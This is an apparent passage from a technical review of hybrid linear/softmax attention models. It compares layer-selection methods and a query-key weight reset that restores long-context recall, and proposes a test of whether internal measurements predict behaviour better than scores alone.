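In *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) chose which layers should use softmax attention without assuming anything about what each layer does. They converted every layer of a Transformer to linear attention, then put back one softmax layer at a time. They trained each version briefly on ordinary text and measured how closely its predictions matched the original model's. The final hybrid kept the softmax layers that had improved the match most.

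They compared this with other ways of choosing layers, including one that skips each layer of the original model and measures the drop in recall. Each hybrid kept a quarter of its softmax layers. These are the scores, from 0 to 1, on RULER, a set of long-text tests that depend heavily on retrieval:

| How the layers were chosen | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 0.461 | 0.690 |
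| Drop in recall when skipped | 0.590 | 0.639 |
| Drop in two-step recall when skipped | 0.551 | 0.716 |
| Rise in perplexity when removed | 0.501 | 0.510 |
| Match with the original when added | 0.754 | 0.863 |

Choosing layers by the match with the original model gave clearly the best RULER scores for both models, even though RULER tests the skill that the recall methods select for. Measuring recall helped more when fewer layers were kept. With an eighth of Qwen's layers kept, choosing by recall scored 0.542, compared with 0.441 for even spacing and 0.662 for the match with the original.

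Part of the winning method's advantage came from adding layers to a converted model instead of removing them from the original. When Li, Yang and colleagues used the same loss but started from the full Transformer and converted the least important layers, Llama's score fell to 0.495, below the 0.590 achieved with recall, while Qwen's fell only to 0.826. The recall methods also remove layers, so a fairer comparison would measure recall after adding each layer to the converted model.

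Measuring recall takes much less compute, because it requires only test runs of an existing model. Li, Yang and colleagues say their selection takes 5 to 6 billion tokens of training. Their procedure uses up to 700 million tokens per layer, which would come to about 25 billion for Qwen's 36 layers. They found that stopping early could cut this by 58% to 74% with little effect on the result.

Their method swaps components inside the model, so it isn't purely behavioural, but it scores each version only by its outputs and uses no knowledge of how the model retrieves. Researchers also arrived at Canon layers and Hydra by comparing scores. The results on layer selection therefore don't support the idea that designers need to understand a mechanism before they can improve it. A recall test may still be a good choice when they can't do the extra training.

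### Recall lost in fine-tuning

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, used knowledge of attention to repair hybrids that had lost an ability. They first fine-tuned several hybrids on worked solutions to mathematics problems, a kind of chain-of-thought training, and the models got better at mathematics but worse at finding a fact in a long text.

Zhou and colleagues argued that chain-of-thought training mainly reinforces attention to nearby tokens, which damages the queries and keys that determine which tokens a softmax layer attends to. Their repair, QK-Restore, resets the query and key weights to their values before fine-tuning and leaves the other weights unchanged. It requires no training, and it applies to every softmax layer in the hybrid, so nobody has to locate the retrieval heads.

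The table gives accuracy on two versions of the search task with 256,000 tokens of text:

| Model and test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypeNet-2B, Single-2 | 56.2% | 41.8% | 40.8% |
| HypeNet-2B, Single-3 | 23.4% | 10.6% | 30.2% |
| HypeNet-9B, Single-2 | 67.2% | 9.4% | 19.6% |
| HypeNet-9B, Single-3 | 52.0% | 22.8% | 42.6% |
| Jet-Nemotron-2B, Single-2 | 22.2% | 11.6% | 7.6% |
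| Jet-Nemotron-2B, Single-3 | 40.6% | 27.8% | 34.0% |

The repair often helps, though usually only partly, and it lowers math scores slightly. Fine-tuning raised HypeNet-9B's MATH500 score from 17.6% to 39.8%, and the repair lowered it to 37.6%. But the repair can also do harm. Training on another set of reasoning examples raised HypeNet-5B's Single-3 score from 75.2% to 91.4%, and the repair then lowered it to 79.4%. The paper calls this a recovery from 75.2%, but that was the score before fine-tuning.

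Further tests on HypeNet-2B support the diagnosis. On Single-2 with 128,000 tokens, the fine-tuned model scored 48.4%. Restoring the query and key weights raised this to 83.2%, while restoring the value weights lowered it to 36.6%. However, an engineer with no theory could have found the best version in a few test runs by restoring each set of weights in turn. Understanding the mechanism saves more work when there are too many possible repairs to try all of them.

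The explanation for why reasoning examples cause the damage is less certain. Ordinary instruction tuning didn't cause it, and HypeNet-9B's score on Single-3 rose from 52.0% to 86.8% after that tuning. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning text being unusually local, with each step depending mostly on the one before. But they also found that the tendency of tokens to recur fades more slowly with distance in reasoning text than in ordinary prose, over about 172 tokens compared with 115. That doesn't fit well with their explanation.

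### What a fair test would require

None of these studies reports using internal measurements to predict a behavioural result in advance, then comparing that prediction with one based on scores. A fairly simple test could use associative recall. Researchers would train perhaps 60 small models of several architectures, with several random seeds each, and keep those that score above 95% with 32 pairs. One team would receive only behavioural results from texts with up to 32 pairs, including likelihoods, accuracy at each position and learning curves. Another team would receive the same results plus restored likelihoods from inside and between the layers. Both teams would predict each model's accuracy with 128 pairs before anyone ran that test.

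The value of the internal measurements would be

gain = average error using scores alone − average error using scores and internal measurements

Both teams would need the same amount of compute, since the compute used for internal measurements could also run more behavioural tests. The team with scores alone should be allowed to design clever tests. On the shuffling task, for example, internal measurements might add little if that team scored parity separately. Some architectures should appear only in the final test, because otherwise a team could do well just by learning that Mamba models tend to fail on long lists.

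If the gain were near zero, engineers choosing between models would have no reason to take internal measurements, even if those measurements correctly explain how the models work. The strongest support for Aryaman Arora and colleagues' proposal would be a clear gain among models with nearly equal scores.

To test whether knowing the mechanism improves design, researchers could build hybrids with ten attention heads each, chosen by recall, by loss or at random, and train them all in the same way with several seeds. The final tests should leave out the dictionary task that produced the recall ranking. They should also include questions that take several retrieval steps, because Bick and colleagues acknowledge that these may depend on components their ranking misses.
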